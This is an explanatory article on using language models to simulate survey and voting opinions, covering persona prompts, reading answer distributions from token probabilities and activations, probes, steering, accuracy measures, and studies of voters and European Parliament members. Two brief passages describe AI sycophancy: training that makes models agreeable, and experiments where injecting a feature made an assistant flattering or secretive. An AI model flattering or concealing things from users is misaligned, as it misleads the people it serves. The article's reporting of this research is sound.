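# Simulating human opinions with language models and measuring what models internally represent

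## How a language model answers a survey question, and how its internals are read

Opinion simulation uses a large language model to estimate how people would answer survey questions. A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict the next word or word fragment. Researchers, pollsters and campaigns give it a *persona prompt*, an instruction or description that asks it to answer as a particular person, group member or politician, and then ask it the survey question. Using many such answers to replace or supplement human respondents is called *silicon sampling*. The result is usually an *answer distribution*, the share of a group, real or simulated, that picks each option.

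Since 2025 researchers have also tried to get these estimates from the model's *activations*, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer while processing a text, instead of from its answer. Jahanparast, Hong and Chang reported in *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?* that such estimates came closer to real survey results than the same models' answers did. The method needs an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, because a company that only sells access to its model normally returns just text and perhaps a few probabilities.

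### From the question to an answer distribution

As a made-up example, a researcher wants to know whether Democrats think the government should spend (A) more, (B) about the same or (C) less on public transport. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) put questions from Pew Research Center polls to nine models and tried three kinds of persona prompt. One gives the party as the answer to an earlier multiple-choice question, another gives it as a free-text reply to a biographical question, and the third tells the model to pretend to be a Democrat. The survey question comes next, and the prompt ends where the letter of the answer should follow.

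Software cuts this prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. In Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, the list has 4,096 entries, and 32 layers then work on it in turn. Each layer has two parts. The attention part carries information from one token's position to another's, and the second part, a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, transforms the information at each position separately. Neither part overwrites what came before. Each computes an update and adds it on:

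h(layer) = h(previous layer) + attention update + MLP update

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this running sum, the *residual stream*, as a channel that carries information between all the layers. At the last token of the prompt, the stream can contain information that attention has brought in from the word "Democrat" and from the wording of the question.

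Finally, the *unembedding* turns the last activations into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. Each score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream. A function called softmax then raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, giving probabilities that are positive and add up to one. If the scores for A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives 67%, 24% and 9%. To get their answer distributions, Santurkar and colleagues took the probabilities of the option letters and rescaled them to add up to one, ignoring every other token. They measured refusals separately.

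Thousands of numbers enter the unembedding, but only three of the resulting scores matter to the survey. Elhage and colleagues found that token embeddings and unembeddings mostly interact with a relatively small fraction of the stream's dimensions, which leaves the others free for passing information between layers. A model could therefore hold information about Democrats and public transport that hardly affects the balance between A, B and C. Experiments are needed to show whether it stores anything useful in those dimensions.

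Researchers can also get a distribution from a model without reading its token probabilities. They can have the model answer many times and count the letters, which gives much the same distribution if nothing else about the sampling changes. Always taking the most likely letter, however, turns 67/24/9 into 100/0/0. Researchers can also ask the model what percentage of Democrats would pick each option. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the task of emulation, in which the model answers as an individual and the distribution comes from many answers, from that of estimation, in which the model predicts the distribution directly.

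Reading a model's token probabilities gives quite different results from asking it to state percentages. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) gave three models questions from the World Values Survey, a cross-national poll, and asked how people in particular countries would answer. On 37% of the questions, the option with the highest stated percentage did not have the highest token probability. The token probabilities were also far too concentrated. Their average entropy, which measures how evenly a distribution is spread, was between 0.17 and 0.51 depending on the model, compared with 0.766 for the real answers and 0.83 to 0.87 for the stated percentages.

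Reading the answer from the first token also has practical problems. A model may begin with "My answer is" instead of a letter (*Survey Response Generation*, 2025), and many providers return probabilities for only the few likeliest tokens, so the probability of an option can be missing. Models also favour certain positions in a list of options. Grief-Albert and colleagues avoided that bias by collecting free-text replies and having a second model sort them into the answer categories, but their results then depended on the second model's judgement.

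Any comparison between a model's answers and its internals depends on the form of the answer, since stated percentages are as much an output as a letter is. If an estimate from activations is more accurate than the token probabilities, it has outperformed only one form of output, and a better prompt might have narrowed the gap.

### Three things that pass for a model's opinion

Language models come in two main kinds. A *base model* has only learned to predict how documents continue. An *instruction-tuned* model has been trained further on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" to make the Assistant's replies suit the developer's preferences. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that this second stage mostly refines one of the many characters the base model can already simulate, though they are unsure how complete this account is.

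A model's *default answer* is the one it gives when the prompt contains the question but no persona. If Marks and colleagues are right, an instruction-tuned model's default answer is that of the Assistant character, though people often read it as the model's own leaning, whereas a base model has no fixed speaker, and its default answer depends on what sort of text the question resembles. Either kind of model's default answers can be compared with those of the whole US public, Mormons, or people over 65 to see whom they resemble, but no group's answers are the correct ones. Santurkar and colleagues made such comparisons for 60 demographic groups and warned against treating the resulting scores as a benchmark to optimise, because a perfect match with the public may not be desirable and a match with every group at once is impossible.

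The *simulated answer* is the answer a model gives under a persona prompt, and it can be right or wrong because it has a human counterpart. For a group, the counterpart is the distribution of the group's answers in a survey. Pollsters compute it by adding up the respondents who chose each option, with weights that correct for the kinds of people the sample underrepresents. For a named politician, the counterpart might be a recorded vote or a published position. For a persona copied from one respondent's profile, it is that respondent's answer.

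Comparing a model's answer probabilities with a group's survey results assumes that the model's uncertainty about the next token matches the variation among the group's members. If the prompt says only "Democrat" and the model gives option A a probability of 67%, the share of Democrats who choose A could also be 67%, but the softmax doesn't guarantee it. Silicon sampling tries to avoid this problem by running the model with many detailed personas. *Reading Between the Tokens* (Ball, Allmendinger and colleagues, 2026), a study of election forecasting, built personas from age, education, employment, political orientation and other traits. It sampled the combinations so that each trait was as common among the personas as in a survey of the real electorate.

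An *internal reading* is an estimate of an opinion or answer distribution that a researcher computes from a model's activations. The data used to tune the computation determines which human data the reading can be compared with. If the researcher tuned it to reproduce survey results, both the reading and the model's simulated answer can be compared with a group's answer distribution. The *internal-output gap* is the difference in accuracy between the reading and the simulated answer on the same question. If the researcher tuned the computation to recognise party programmes, the reading measures how strongly a persona activates material associated with a party, and estimating a vote share from it takes further steps.

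Researchers differ on whether to treat any of the three as an opinion in the ordinary sense. In *The Potential and Challenges of Evaluating Attitudes, Opinions, and Values*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) start from a social science definition in which an attitude requires an object, an evaluation and an agent who evaluates, and they treat the model as the agent. Ball and colleagues are more cautious. They argue that activations reflect statistical associations between kinds of people and political outcomes, and that their results do not imply that models hold preferences. Their usage seems safer for internal readings, because a reading taken under a Democratic persona is an estimate about Democrats, and even an accurate estimate would not be evidence that the model sides with them.

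### Probes, autoencoders and steering

Activations are unlabeled. No single entry in a list of 4,096 numbers means "Democrat", and single entries often help represent several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are weighted combinations of the entries. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the idea that concepts correspond to directions as a useful approximation with known counterexamples.

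A *linear probe* is the simplest tool built on that idea. It multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the products, and the sum predicts some property of the text. To predict a whole answer distribution, the researcher computes one such sum for each option and applies softmax to the sums. Finding the weights requires labelled data, meaning examples with both the activations and the right answer. A fitting procedure adjusts the weights until the predictions match the labels as closely as possible.

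Ball and colleagues took their labels from voting-advice websites, where parties or candidates state their positions on a list of issues. The German site, Wahl-O-Mat, also publishes each party's explanation of its stance. They ran the statements through the models, averaged the activations over all tokens, and fitted one probe per party to distinguish that party's statements from the other parties'. On statements held back from fitting, the probes scored above 0.96 on F1, a measure of classification accuracy with a maximum of 1. Probes fitted to shuffled labels scored about 0.33. In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) instead fitted a probe to Pew answer distributions, using 128 numbers from a single attention component of Mistral-7B, and tested it on groups left out of the fitting.

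When a probe is fitted to survey answers, some of its advantage over the model's own answers may come from that survey data rather than from anything the model had learned. Leaving the tested group out of the fitting does not fully rule this out, because other groups' answers to the same question provide a lot of information about that group's answers.

A *sparse autoencoder* needs no labels for fitting. It is a separate network that rewrites an activation vector h as a short list z of active *features*, drawn from a dictionary several times larger than the vector, and then rebuilds the vector from that list. In the standard version, training minimises

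‖h − rebuilt h‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where the first term is the error of the rebuilding and the second is a penalty that keeps most features at zero. The constant λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. Someone still has to find out what each feature stands for, usually by collecting the passages on which it is most active. Barez and colleagues list several ways in which this goes wrong: features can duplicate one another, a specific feature can absorb part of a general one, and a second training run from a different random start can yield different features.

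*Steering* means changing activations while the model runs to see whether its output changes. The researcher might add a multiple of some direction to the residual stream, or delete a feature. Marks and colleagues cite experiments with features that are active on human text full of flattery, secrecy or sarcasm; injecting one of them made the Assistant flattering, secretive or sarcastic. (Survey studies sometimes call persona prompting "steering" as well. That changes the input to the computation and leaves the computation itself alone.)

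Steering is needed because a successful probe shows only that information is present in the activations, not that the model uses it. Similarly, an accountant could guess employees' ages from the pension entries in a payroll file, even if the program that calculates their pay never uses age. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) notes that early work largely assumed that models use what probes find, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, which interventions must then confirm. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), deleting features that both the probe and the model relied on flipped the model's output substantially more than deleting the same number of features that only the probe relied on.

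A forecaster can benefit from an accurate reading of a model's internals even if the model never uses the information behind that reading. But anyone who wants to explain or change the model's answers needs evidence that the model uses that information.

### Measuring the distance from real answers

To say that one estimate is closer than another requires a measure of distance between answer distributions. The *Kullback-Leibler divergence* of an estimate Q from the real distribution P is

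D(P‖Q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the two shares for option i. It is zero when the shares match, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. Roughly, it gives the average extra surprise of someone who expects Q while the answers come from P.

Suppose real answers to a yes/no question split 60/40, the model's token probabilities are 90/10, and a probe's estimate is 65/35. Then:

- for the model, 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1) = −0.243 + 0.555 ≈ 0.311 nats
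- for the probe, 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.65) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.35) = −0.048 + 0.053 ≈ 0.005 nats

Most of the model's penalty comes from the minority answer, which it gave 10% when the real share was 40%. If it had given that answer 0%, the divergence would have been infinite. The measure penalizes overconfidence heavily, so token probabilities that are too concentrated score badly. It is also asymmetric, so swapping the real and model splits changes the result to 0.226.

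The *Wasserstein distance* measures how far answers must move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. Each share of answers moved is multiplied by the number of steps it travels, and the distance is the smallest possible total. In the example, the model has 30 percentage points on the wrong option, one step away, so its distance is 0.30. The probe's distance is 0.05. For the same three splits, the probe's error is 83% smaller than the model's by Wasserstein distance and 98% smaller by Kullback-Leibler divergence, so percentage improvements from studies that use different measures are not comparable.

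For ordered options, the Wasserstein distance has a clear advantage over Kullback-Leibler divergence because it measures how far apart answers are on the scale. Santurkar and colleagues imagine a question to which everyone answers "a great deal", while one model puts all its probability on "a fair amount" and another puts all of it on "not at all". Kullback-Leibler divergence is infinite for both models, but the Wasserstein distance is 1 for the first and, on a four-point scale, 3 for the second. Santurkar and colleagues convert this distance into an alignment score by dividing it by the largest possible distance and subtracting the result from 1, which would give 0.70 for the model in the yes/no example and 0.95 for the probe. Categories with no natural order have no meaningful steps between them, so Ball and colleagues use the Jensen-Shannon distance instead, a symmetric and bounded relative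 of the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

The real split also has sampling error. If the 60/40 came from 100 randomly chosen people, its standard error would be about 5 percentage points. A survey of that size couldn't distinguish the probe's 65/35 from a perfect match, but the model's 90/10 would still be six standard errors away.

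## The case for simulating voters and politicians with personas

Halving a survey's standard error takes about four times as many respondents, and respondents are getting harder to reach. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (Gong, Sanders and Schneier, 2026) begins its case for simulation with this problem. Non-response has risen steeply, polls cover some demographic groups less well than they used to, and the statistical corrections take time and money. A language model has learned from huge numbers of political arguments on social media and in forums. Researchers can query it thousands of times as easily as once, and candidates or local governments that could never pay for a poll could afford to query a model.

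Simulating survey responses costs little. Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 complete a set of 27 questions on immigration and ethics 60,360 times. This cost about $604 with the questions split over several prompts and $302 with all of them in one. They also counted 75 preprints since the start of 2023 that made substantial use of silicon sampling. Companies have tried it too. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes a method that PyMC Labs developed with Colgate-Palmolive, in which a model writes free-text replies and software places them on a rating scale. Over 57 surveys about personal-care products, its rankings of purchase intent reached about 90% of the reliability that people show when they take a survey twice.

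### Algorithmic fidelity

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) named silicon sampling and ran its first large test in *Out of One, Many*. They argued that GPT-3, released by OpenAI in 2020, contained many biases that matched many kinds of people, and that a suitable prompt could select among them. Most discussions of bias in language models had treated it as one property of the whole model. They tested GPT-3 for *algorithmic fidelity*, the degree to which relationships between ideas, attitudes and social circumstances in a model mirror those in human subgroups.

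Argyle and colleagues set four criteria for algorithmic fidelity. Readers should be unable to tell generated answers from human ones, and they should be able to guess the persona's traits from its answers. The answers should follow naturally from the prompt in form, tone and content. Together, they should show the same relationships between ideas, demographics and behaviour as human data do. Argyle and colleagues set no numerical thresholds but asked for repeated support across groups, measures and data sources.

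Internet text over-represents some kinds of people, and silicon sampling includes a correction for this. If V is a vote and B a person's background, then

P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B)

where the sum runs over all backgrounds. The model has to supply only the first factor, how people with a given background vote. The second factor, how common each background is, comes from a representative survey. Suppose a model gives a Republican vote a probability of 95% for Republicans, 5% for Democrats and 50% for independents. If 25% of its training text came from Republicans, 55% from Democrats and 20% from independents, its overall estimate of the Republican vote would be 36.5%. In an electorate with 40% Republicans, 40% Democrats and 20% independents, the same three probabilities give 50%.

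In their first study, Argyle and colleagues used an earlier survey whose participants had listed four words describing Democrats or Republicans. They wrote a short first-person backstory for each participant and had GPT-3 use it to produce its own list. They showed human and generated lists to 2,873 people, who thought 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's came from humans. These judges guessed the writer's party correctly for 60.1% of the human lists and 52.8% of GPT-3's. Chance would be 33%, so the generated lists carried information about their supposed writers, though somewhat less than the human lists did.

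The second study was about votes. Each backstory described one respondent to the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey, giving their race, gender, age, ideology, party identification, church attendance and a few other traits. The backstory ended with a phrase such as "In 2016, I voted for", and Argyle and colleagues recorded the probabilities the model assigned to the two candidates' names.

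| Election | Republican share, GPT-3 | Republican share, ANES | Same vote as the matching respondent | Tetrachoric correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 39.1% | 40.4% | 85% | 0.90 |
| 2016 | 43.2% | 47.7% | 87% | 0.92 |
| 2020 | 47.2% | 41.2% | 89% | 0.94 |

The tetrachoric correlation estimates how strongly two yes/no variables would correlate if each reflected an underlying continuous tendency. GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, so it could not have included the 2020 result.

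These correlations helped make silicon sampling popular, but they are less impressive than they look because the backstories included party identification, which alone predicts most American votes. GPT-3 agreed with strong partisans 97% of the time. For pure independents, who have no party to predict from, agreement was between 53% and 62%, not far above chance. Argyle and colleagues reply that political scientists also find independents hard to predict. GPT-3's overall vote shares were also off by 4.5 points in 2016 and by 6 points in the other direction in 2020, which is enough to call a close election wrongly.

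In the third study, GPT-3 received a respondent's answers to eleven ANES questions and predicted the twelfth. Argyle and colleagues then used Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, to compare how strongly each pair of questions was associated in the human and simulated data. The average difference was only −0.026. They did not claim to simulate particular individuals. They recommended the method, which had cost $29 in their word-list study, mainly for preparing human research: trying out question wordings, finding relationships worth testing and writing analysis plans.

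Later work supports part of this. *Answering the persona, not the person* reports that adding a country label to the prompt raised the median correlation between simulated and real country averages in the European Social Survey from −0.03 to 0.52, so even a very short persona can matter a lot. Lam and colleagues created one persona for each of 2,012 Singaporeans in the World Values Survey and simulated each persona 30 times. GPT-5.4 reproduced average opinions moderately well, but its answers varied too little. Lam and colleagues also mapped which answers tended to go together across the whole questionnaire, and the simulated map looked little like the human one. Comparing questions two at a time, as Argyle and colleagues did, can miss this failure.

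### Five faults and their remedies

Defenders of simulation mostly accept findings like these but dispute what follows from them. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sorts the known faults into five groups and argues that researchers can work on all of them.

Simulated people are too alike, which Anthis and colleagues call the problem of diversity. In a game where players pick a number from 11 to 20, models nearly always chose 19 or 20, while people's choices varied widely around a median of 17. They use "bias" to mean inaccuracy about particular groups, which can differ from social bias. A model that avoids stereotypes by making half of all chief executives women is inaccurate, since about 90% of Fortune 500 chief executives are men. The third problem, sycophancy, comes from training models to please their users, which also makes simulated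 people too agreeable.

Anthis and colleagues propose richer prompts, fine-tuning, steering and a change of role for these three faults. The researcher can ask the model to predict as an expert how voters will answer, instead of telling it to be a voter. The other two faults are harder to fix. A model may match human answers by a process quite unlike human thought ("alienness"), and it may fail on populations or questions outside existing research ("generalization"). They offer less for these two, suggesting better theories of what models do, progress in interpretability, and repeated testing on data the model cannot have seen.

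The best evidence Anthis and colleagues cite is a study by Hewitt and colleagues of 70 survey experiments on representative US samples. GPT-4's predictions of the experimental effects scored 91% on a correlation measure adjusted for measurement error, compared with 84% for laypeople's predictions. Two versions of the older GPT-3 scored −9% and 25%, so models improved quickly. But the study did not report how well GPT-4 did on the effects that people found hard to predict, which are the ones researchers would most want help with. Anthis and colleagues therefore recommend using simulation now for pilot and exploratory studies, where a false lead does little harm, and treat complete studies without human subjects as a later goal.

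### Personas without respondents

Argyle and colleagues' design needs the profiles of people who have already taken a survey, which a pollster doesn't have before running one. In *Random Silicon Sampling*, Sun, Lee and colleagues (2024) used only group-level data. They built each persona by drawing eight traits at random, each from its distribution among 5,441 respondents to the 2020 ANES, and asked GPT-3.5 how the persona would vote. In ten runs, between 56.6% and 58.0% of the personas chose Biden, compared with 58.9% of the respondents.

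Personas copied from the actual respondents did worse, at 55.6%. If GPT-3.5 modelled each kind of voter well, the random sample should have been less accurate, because drawing traits separately produces many unlikely people, such as strong Republicans with very liberal views. Errors for different personas probably cancelled out, so a close match on one total is weak evidence that the model got the groups right.

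The results for ten other questions, on topics such as gay marriage, refugees and gun regulation, show the same pattern. The Kullback-Leibler divergence averaged 0.0004 nats for the presidential vote, but for these questions it averaged 0.25 among white respondents and 0.63 among Black respondents. For comparison, predicting a 90/10 split when the real split is 60/40 gives a divergence of 0.31.

### Interviews and invented life stories

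A list of demographic traits leaves out most of what distinguishes one person from another. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) tried to capture the rest through interviews. They built an AI voice interviewer that talked to 1,052 US adults for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on society. Participants also answered the General Social Survey (GSS), a standard survey of American attitudes, took a personality test and played economic games for money, then repeated all three two weeks later. To simulate a participant, Park and colleagues put the interview transcript in the prompt and told the model to answer as that person. They removed GSS questions that overlapped with the interview.

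The 2024 version of the study became well known for its finding that the simulations predicted participants' answers 85% as well as the participants' own earlier answers did. The current version uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and makes more comparisons:

| Method | GSS answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| A paragraph by the participant about themselves | 59.7% |
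| Demographic persona | 60.4% |
| The participant's answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers together | 72.8% |
| Smaller model fine-tuned on other participants, with the same information | 75.2% |
| The participant, two weeks later | 79.5% |

A demographic persona, the usual tool of silicon sampling, gains about one percentage point over the baseline in the first row, which gives everyone the same answer. Interviews and surveys together cover two thirds of the distance from that baseline to people's own consistency. Decision trees, a conventional statistical method, got 72.6% when trained on other participants' answers to the question being predicted. Opus 5.5 did as well without needing those answers.

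The richer prompts also made the simulated population more realistic. With demographic personas, the standard deviation of answers was 70% of the human value, and simulated experimental effects were typically 8.2 times too large. With interviews and surveys, the standard deviation rose to 87% of the human value, and the effects were typically 4.9 times too large. But in the economic games, no prompted simulation beat predicting the average choice for everyone. Park and colleagues suspect that interviews reveal people's professed values better than how they act on them when money is at stake.

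Some of the gain comes from reading answers in the transcripts as much as from simulating people. The transcripts state the answer to about one GSS question in ten outright and give a basis for inferring it for about four in ten. The interviews could also be shorter, since deleting 80% of each transcript lowered accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%. But each participant received $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments, so the method keeps part of the expense that simulation was meant to remove. Park and colleagues recommend it when the same simulated people will be used for many purposes.

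A model can also write the life stories itself, at almost no cost. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, using about a million personas from six open-weight models. The simplest personas had only an age, sex, race and state, drawn from census data. For more detailed personas, a model added facts such as income and occupation, then opinions and tastes. For the most detailed, it wrote a free-form description.

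Adding detail to the personas made the results less accurate. In simulations of the 2024 US presidential election with 1,000 personas per state, the census-only personas came closest to the real result, and each addition moved the vote further toward the Democrats. When Llama 3.1 70B both wrote the descriptions and cast the votes, the Democrats won every state. The same shift appeared in simulations of the 2016 and 2020 elections, even though the training text presumably included those results. Outside politics, personas with more model-written detail preferred greener cars and liberal arts degrees, and chose *La La Land* over *Transformers*. The descriptions became more positive and more subjective as they grew longer.

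One reply is that the problem is where the personas' details come from. Park and colleagues took theirs from real people, and their simulations based on interviews and surveys leaned conservative by only 0.01 standard deviations on the 92 GSS questions related to ideology. Li and colleagues interpret their own result similarly. They still expect simulation to become useful, and they want researchers to calibrate personas against real data and test them on shared benchmarks.

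Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, try to fix the problems with invented backstories by changing how models write them. They argue that instruction tuning narrows the range of voices a model can produce, so they use base models. The model answers open-ended interview questions in sequence, with its earlier answers in view, while a second model rejects replies that contradict the story or wander into irrelevant text. They produced about 40,000 backstories this way, used a demographic survey to find out who each one described, and matched them to the human respondents of existing studies.

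Personas with long backstories were tested on what Democrats and Republicans think of each other, since a model might answer as outsiders imagine a Democrat would and still do well on ordinary opinion questions. One test used Pew questions about whether each party's members have traits such as morality and intelligence. In the human data, people rated their own party about 1.6 points higher than its opponents rated it. Mistral-Small gave gaps of only 0.05 and 0.12 points for the two parties with a persona in question-and-answer form, and 1.02 and 1.07 with the long backstories.

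A harder test was to predict what people believe the other party thinks. Real partisans exaggerate the other party's views, and Llama 3.1 70B with simple personas got the direction of this error wrong. The backstories corrected the direction, though for Democrats they reproduced only a small part of the effect. Across the studies, they reduced the Wasserstein distance to human answers by up to 87%. Longer stories helped, and so did the consistency check, which cut the distance by 41% for Democratic personas and 54% for Republican ones. Republican personas still matched human answers less well in most settings. None of the studies tested vote shares, so it is unclear whether such backstories would stop the drift that Li and colleagues found.

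### Training on surveys and asking for percentages

Another approach keeps the persona short and changes the model. Most text on the internet doesn't identify its author's demographic groups, whereas polls link groups to opinions explicitly. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) introduces SubPOP, a collection of survey results 6.5 times larger than earlier ones, and uses it to train models to predict each group's answer distribution. This reduced the Wasserstein distance to the human distributions by 32–46% compared with the best alternatives. Fine-tuned models still need good information about people. In Park and colleagues' study, the fine-tuned model scored 75.2% with interviews and surveys but only 62.2% with demographics alone. Fine-tuning also requires survey data and access to the model's parameters, and fitting a probe to the activations can use much the same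 data with less computation.

The simplest method is to ask the model what percentage of a group would give each answer. Gong, Sanders and Schneier compared this with persona answers on 84 policy questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, which surveyed about 60,000 Americans. They divided the public into 20 groups by ideology, race and gender. For each question and group, GPT-4o-mini answered twenty times as a member of the group and, separately, stated all the percentages at once.

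The stated distribution was closer to the human one in 77.3% of the 1,680 cases. The two methods differed most in the spread of answers. The standard deviation of the persona answers was 0.423 too low on average, often because all twenty were identical, while that of the stated distributions was 0.042 too high. Gong and colleagues could also partly predict the size of a stated distribution's error from the question and the group (an R² of about 0.53 on new questions). These errors tended to be larger for conservatives. They could not predict the error of the persona answers at all. A pollster could use such predictions to decide which questions to ask the model and which to ask people. Gong and colleagues expect models to be most valuable as a supplement to human polls.

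The comparison is a little unfair to silicon sampling. All twenty simulated members of a group had the same three traits, whereas Argyle and colleagues gave every simulated voter a different background, which creates some variety by itself. GPT-4o-mini's training data extends past the survey's publication, so it may include summaries of the results.

Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, suggest that asking for percentages works better because a model can often describe a distribution that it cannot sample from. They show this first with a coin. The prompt tells the model how likely the coin is to land heads and asks for one flip. The token probabilities for heads and tails should match the stated chances, but they are far off. The model comes much closer when it writes out 30 flips in a row or states the chances as percentages.

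They repeated the comparison with opinion questions from US and international surveys and with ratings of how much people wanted to read certain books. Their measure was total variation, the share of answers that would have to change to make two distributions equal. GPT-4's stated percentages were off by 0.229 on average, its sequences of 30 answers by 0.278 and its token probabilities by 0.550. Giving every option the same share would score 0.363, so reading GPT-4's token probabilities was worse than assuming nothing. Meister and colleagues define the *knowledge-to-simulation gap* as

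(error of the 30-answer sequence ÷ error of the stated percentages) − 1

which for GPT-4 is 0.278/0.229 − 1, or about 21%. Across five models it ranged from 9% to 44%. Both quantities are outputs, so this differs from the internal-output gap, but it shows that a model's sampled answers can understate what it is able to report.

They advise having the model give the percentages and leaving the random draws to ordinary software. Showing a model the group's actual answers to the five most similar questions also worked better than using a persona alone for every model but GPT-3.5, and it reduced stereotyping. Models playing Democrats had chosen "very likely" 25% of the time when asked about reading a given book, compared with 12% for real Democrats. Asking for percentages has a drawback for anyone who wants simulated people, because separate percentages for each question don't show which answers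 go together. Researchers also can't ask follow-up questions, as Gong and colleagues acknowledge.

For two datasets, Meister and colleagues asked people to guess the same distributions as GPT-4. GPT-4's best error was 0.204, compared with 0.250 for people. Meister and colleagues consider this a low bar because people are bad at guessing the other party's views, and they note that nobody would base a social survey on participants' guesses about others.

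### Simulated legislators

Politicians are in some ways better suited to simulation than anonymous voters. Many of them appear in models' training data, their party affiliations are public, and simulations can be tested against an exact record of their votes. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier, 2025) simulated 710 members in 47 important votes from 2024, a total of 27,770 decisions. Each persona gave the member's name, age, gender, birthplace, country, national party and European group, the alliance in which national parties sit. To explain the proposal, the prompt included the speeches made on behalf of each group in the debate, in random order and without names. The model then output a vote for, a vote against or an abstention. The training data of the best-performing model, Llama 3.1 70B, ended before the first of these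 votes, according to its developer.

It reached a weighted F1 score of 0.793, compared with 0.666 for always voting with the majority. This version of F1 averages the scores for the three voting options, weighted by how often each occurs. It also correctly predicted the majority position of a European group in 86% of cases. It was most accurate for the centrist, centre-left and green groups and least accurate for the far left and the right-wing groups. It almost never predicted an abstention, although members abstained in about 6% of decisions. Kreutner and colleagues suggest that members often abstain for strategic reasons, for example when their national party and European group disagree, and that models miss such conflicts.

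The test is smaller than the number of decisions suggests, because members of a European group mostly vote together. The model was in effect predicting a few hundred group positions, and a fairer baseline would use each party's past votes. In a test with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, most of the improvement came from adding party. The model scored 0.681 with only the member's name, hardly better than the majority rule. Adding the national party raised the score to 0.722, and adding every other trait raised it only to 0.728.

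Letting the model reason in free text before it voted improved the best score from 0.772 to 0.793. Reasoning did not raise the overall score of the small Qwen2.5-7B, but it made the model less likely to vote for everything and better at recognising votes against and abstentions. This matters because the models' default answers were one-sided. Without a persona, Llama 3.1 70B supported 43 of the 47 proposals, which put it closest to the centre-left and liberal groups.

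To find out whether the speeches caused this, Kreutner and colleagues had the model rewrite each one to argue the opposite side. Without a persona, the model then supported 32 proposals, down from 43. With personas, members of the centrist, centre-left and green groups mostly kept their votes, while those of the far left and the right-wing groups switched to voting against much more often. The far-left and right-wing personas seem to have influenced the model less, so the arguments in the prompt could more easily decide the vote.

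## The case that simulated answers are not public opinion

In March 2026 the news site Axios reported that 88% of Americans considered maternal mortality a serious problem. 50+1, a site that collects polls, explained that the respondents were computer programs that a company called Aaru had built from demographic and other data. Axios did not mention this at first, and the New Statesman (2026) reported that the omission drew criticism. Aaru had not interviewed anyone, though a real survey might well have produced a similar figure.

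That objection would hold even if simulations became very accurate. Other objections are about differences between simulated and real groups, which better models or prompts could in principle remove.

### Measuring opinion and forecasting it

In *Frontiers in Making up People*, the computer scientist Ben Recht (2026) distinguishes measurements of something that exists now from forecasts of a quantity that nobody has observed yet, such as a count of ballots. Forecasters don't need to talk to voters, and some predict elections from presidential approval, economic growth and incumbency. Recht agrees that language models are excellent at prediction. But a persona-prompted model only estimates what a survey would find. A journalist who reports that estimate as public opinion presents a forecast as a measurement.

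Silver Bulletin's *AI polls are fake polls* also argues that silicon sampling, unlike polling, produces no new information about people, because it works from training text and demographic prompts.

The usual reply is that polls are models too. Strength In Numbers' *All polls are models now* (2026) gives the main evidence. The response rate of Pew's telephone polls fell from 36% in 1997 to 6% in 2018, and even the most rigorous random-sample surveys now get between 1.6% and 3.4%. Pollsters have to correct for the people who don't answer, and how they do it affects the result. When Strength In Numbers reweighted its own surveys of voting intentions for Congress under four defensible assumptions about party membership, the Democratic lead ranged from 7.1 to 9.2 points.

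Some polls come even closer to simulation. In multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP), a statistical model estimates from interviews how each type of person would answer, and the pollster averages these estimates, weighting each type by its share of the population. Argyle and colleagues' silicon sampling combines estimates the same way, but it uses a language model instead of interviews to estimate how people with a given background vote.

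A simple weighted poll shows why this matters. Its estimate is

Σ wᵢyᵢ

where yᵢ is a respondent's answer (1 for yes, 0 for no) and wᵢ is the share of the population that the respondent stands for. The pollster's model determines the weights, but people determine the answers. If a tenth of the public changes its mind, the answers in the next poll will change, whatever the weights are. In a silicon sample the model supplies the answers as well, and they stay the same until someone changes the model or the prompt. Nate Silver makes this point in Silver Bulletin about young Black men who voted for Trump. A model might estimate their views reasonably well from past data, but it would miss a shift in them.

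The comparison with polls is strongest for people whom polls fail to reach, because a language model's guess about them might be no worse than the pollster's. If 2% of a sample responds, the pollster has to assume that, after weighting, these people resemble the other 98%. In 2020 that assumption failed even for the academic ANES survey, which had a response rate of 36.7%. Its weighted estimate put Biden 11.2 points ahead, but he won by 4.5. Trump supporters had been less likely to respond than other people with the same demographics, so weighting by demographics could not correct the error.

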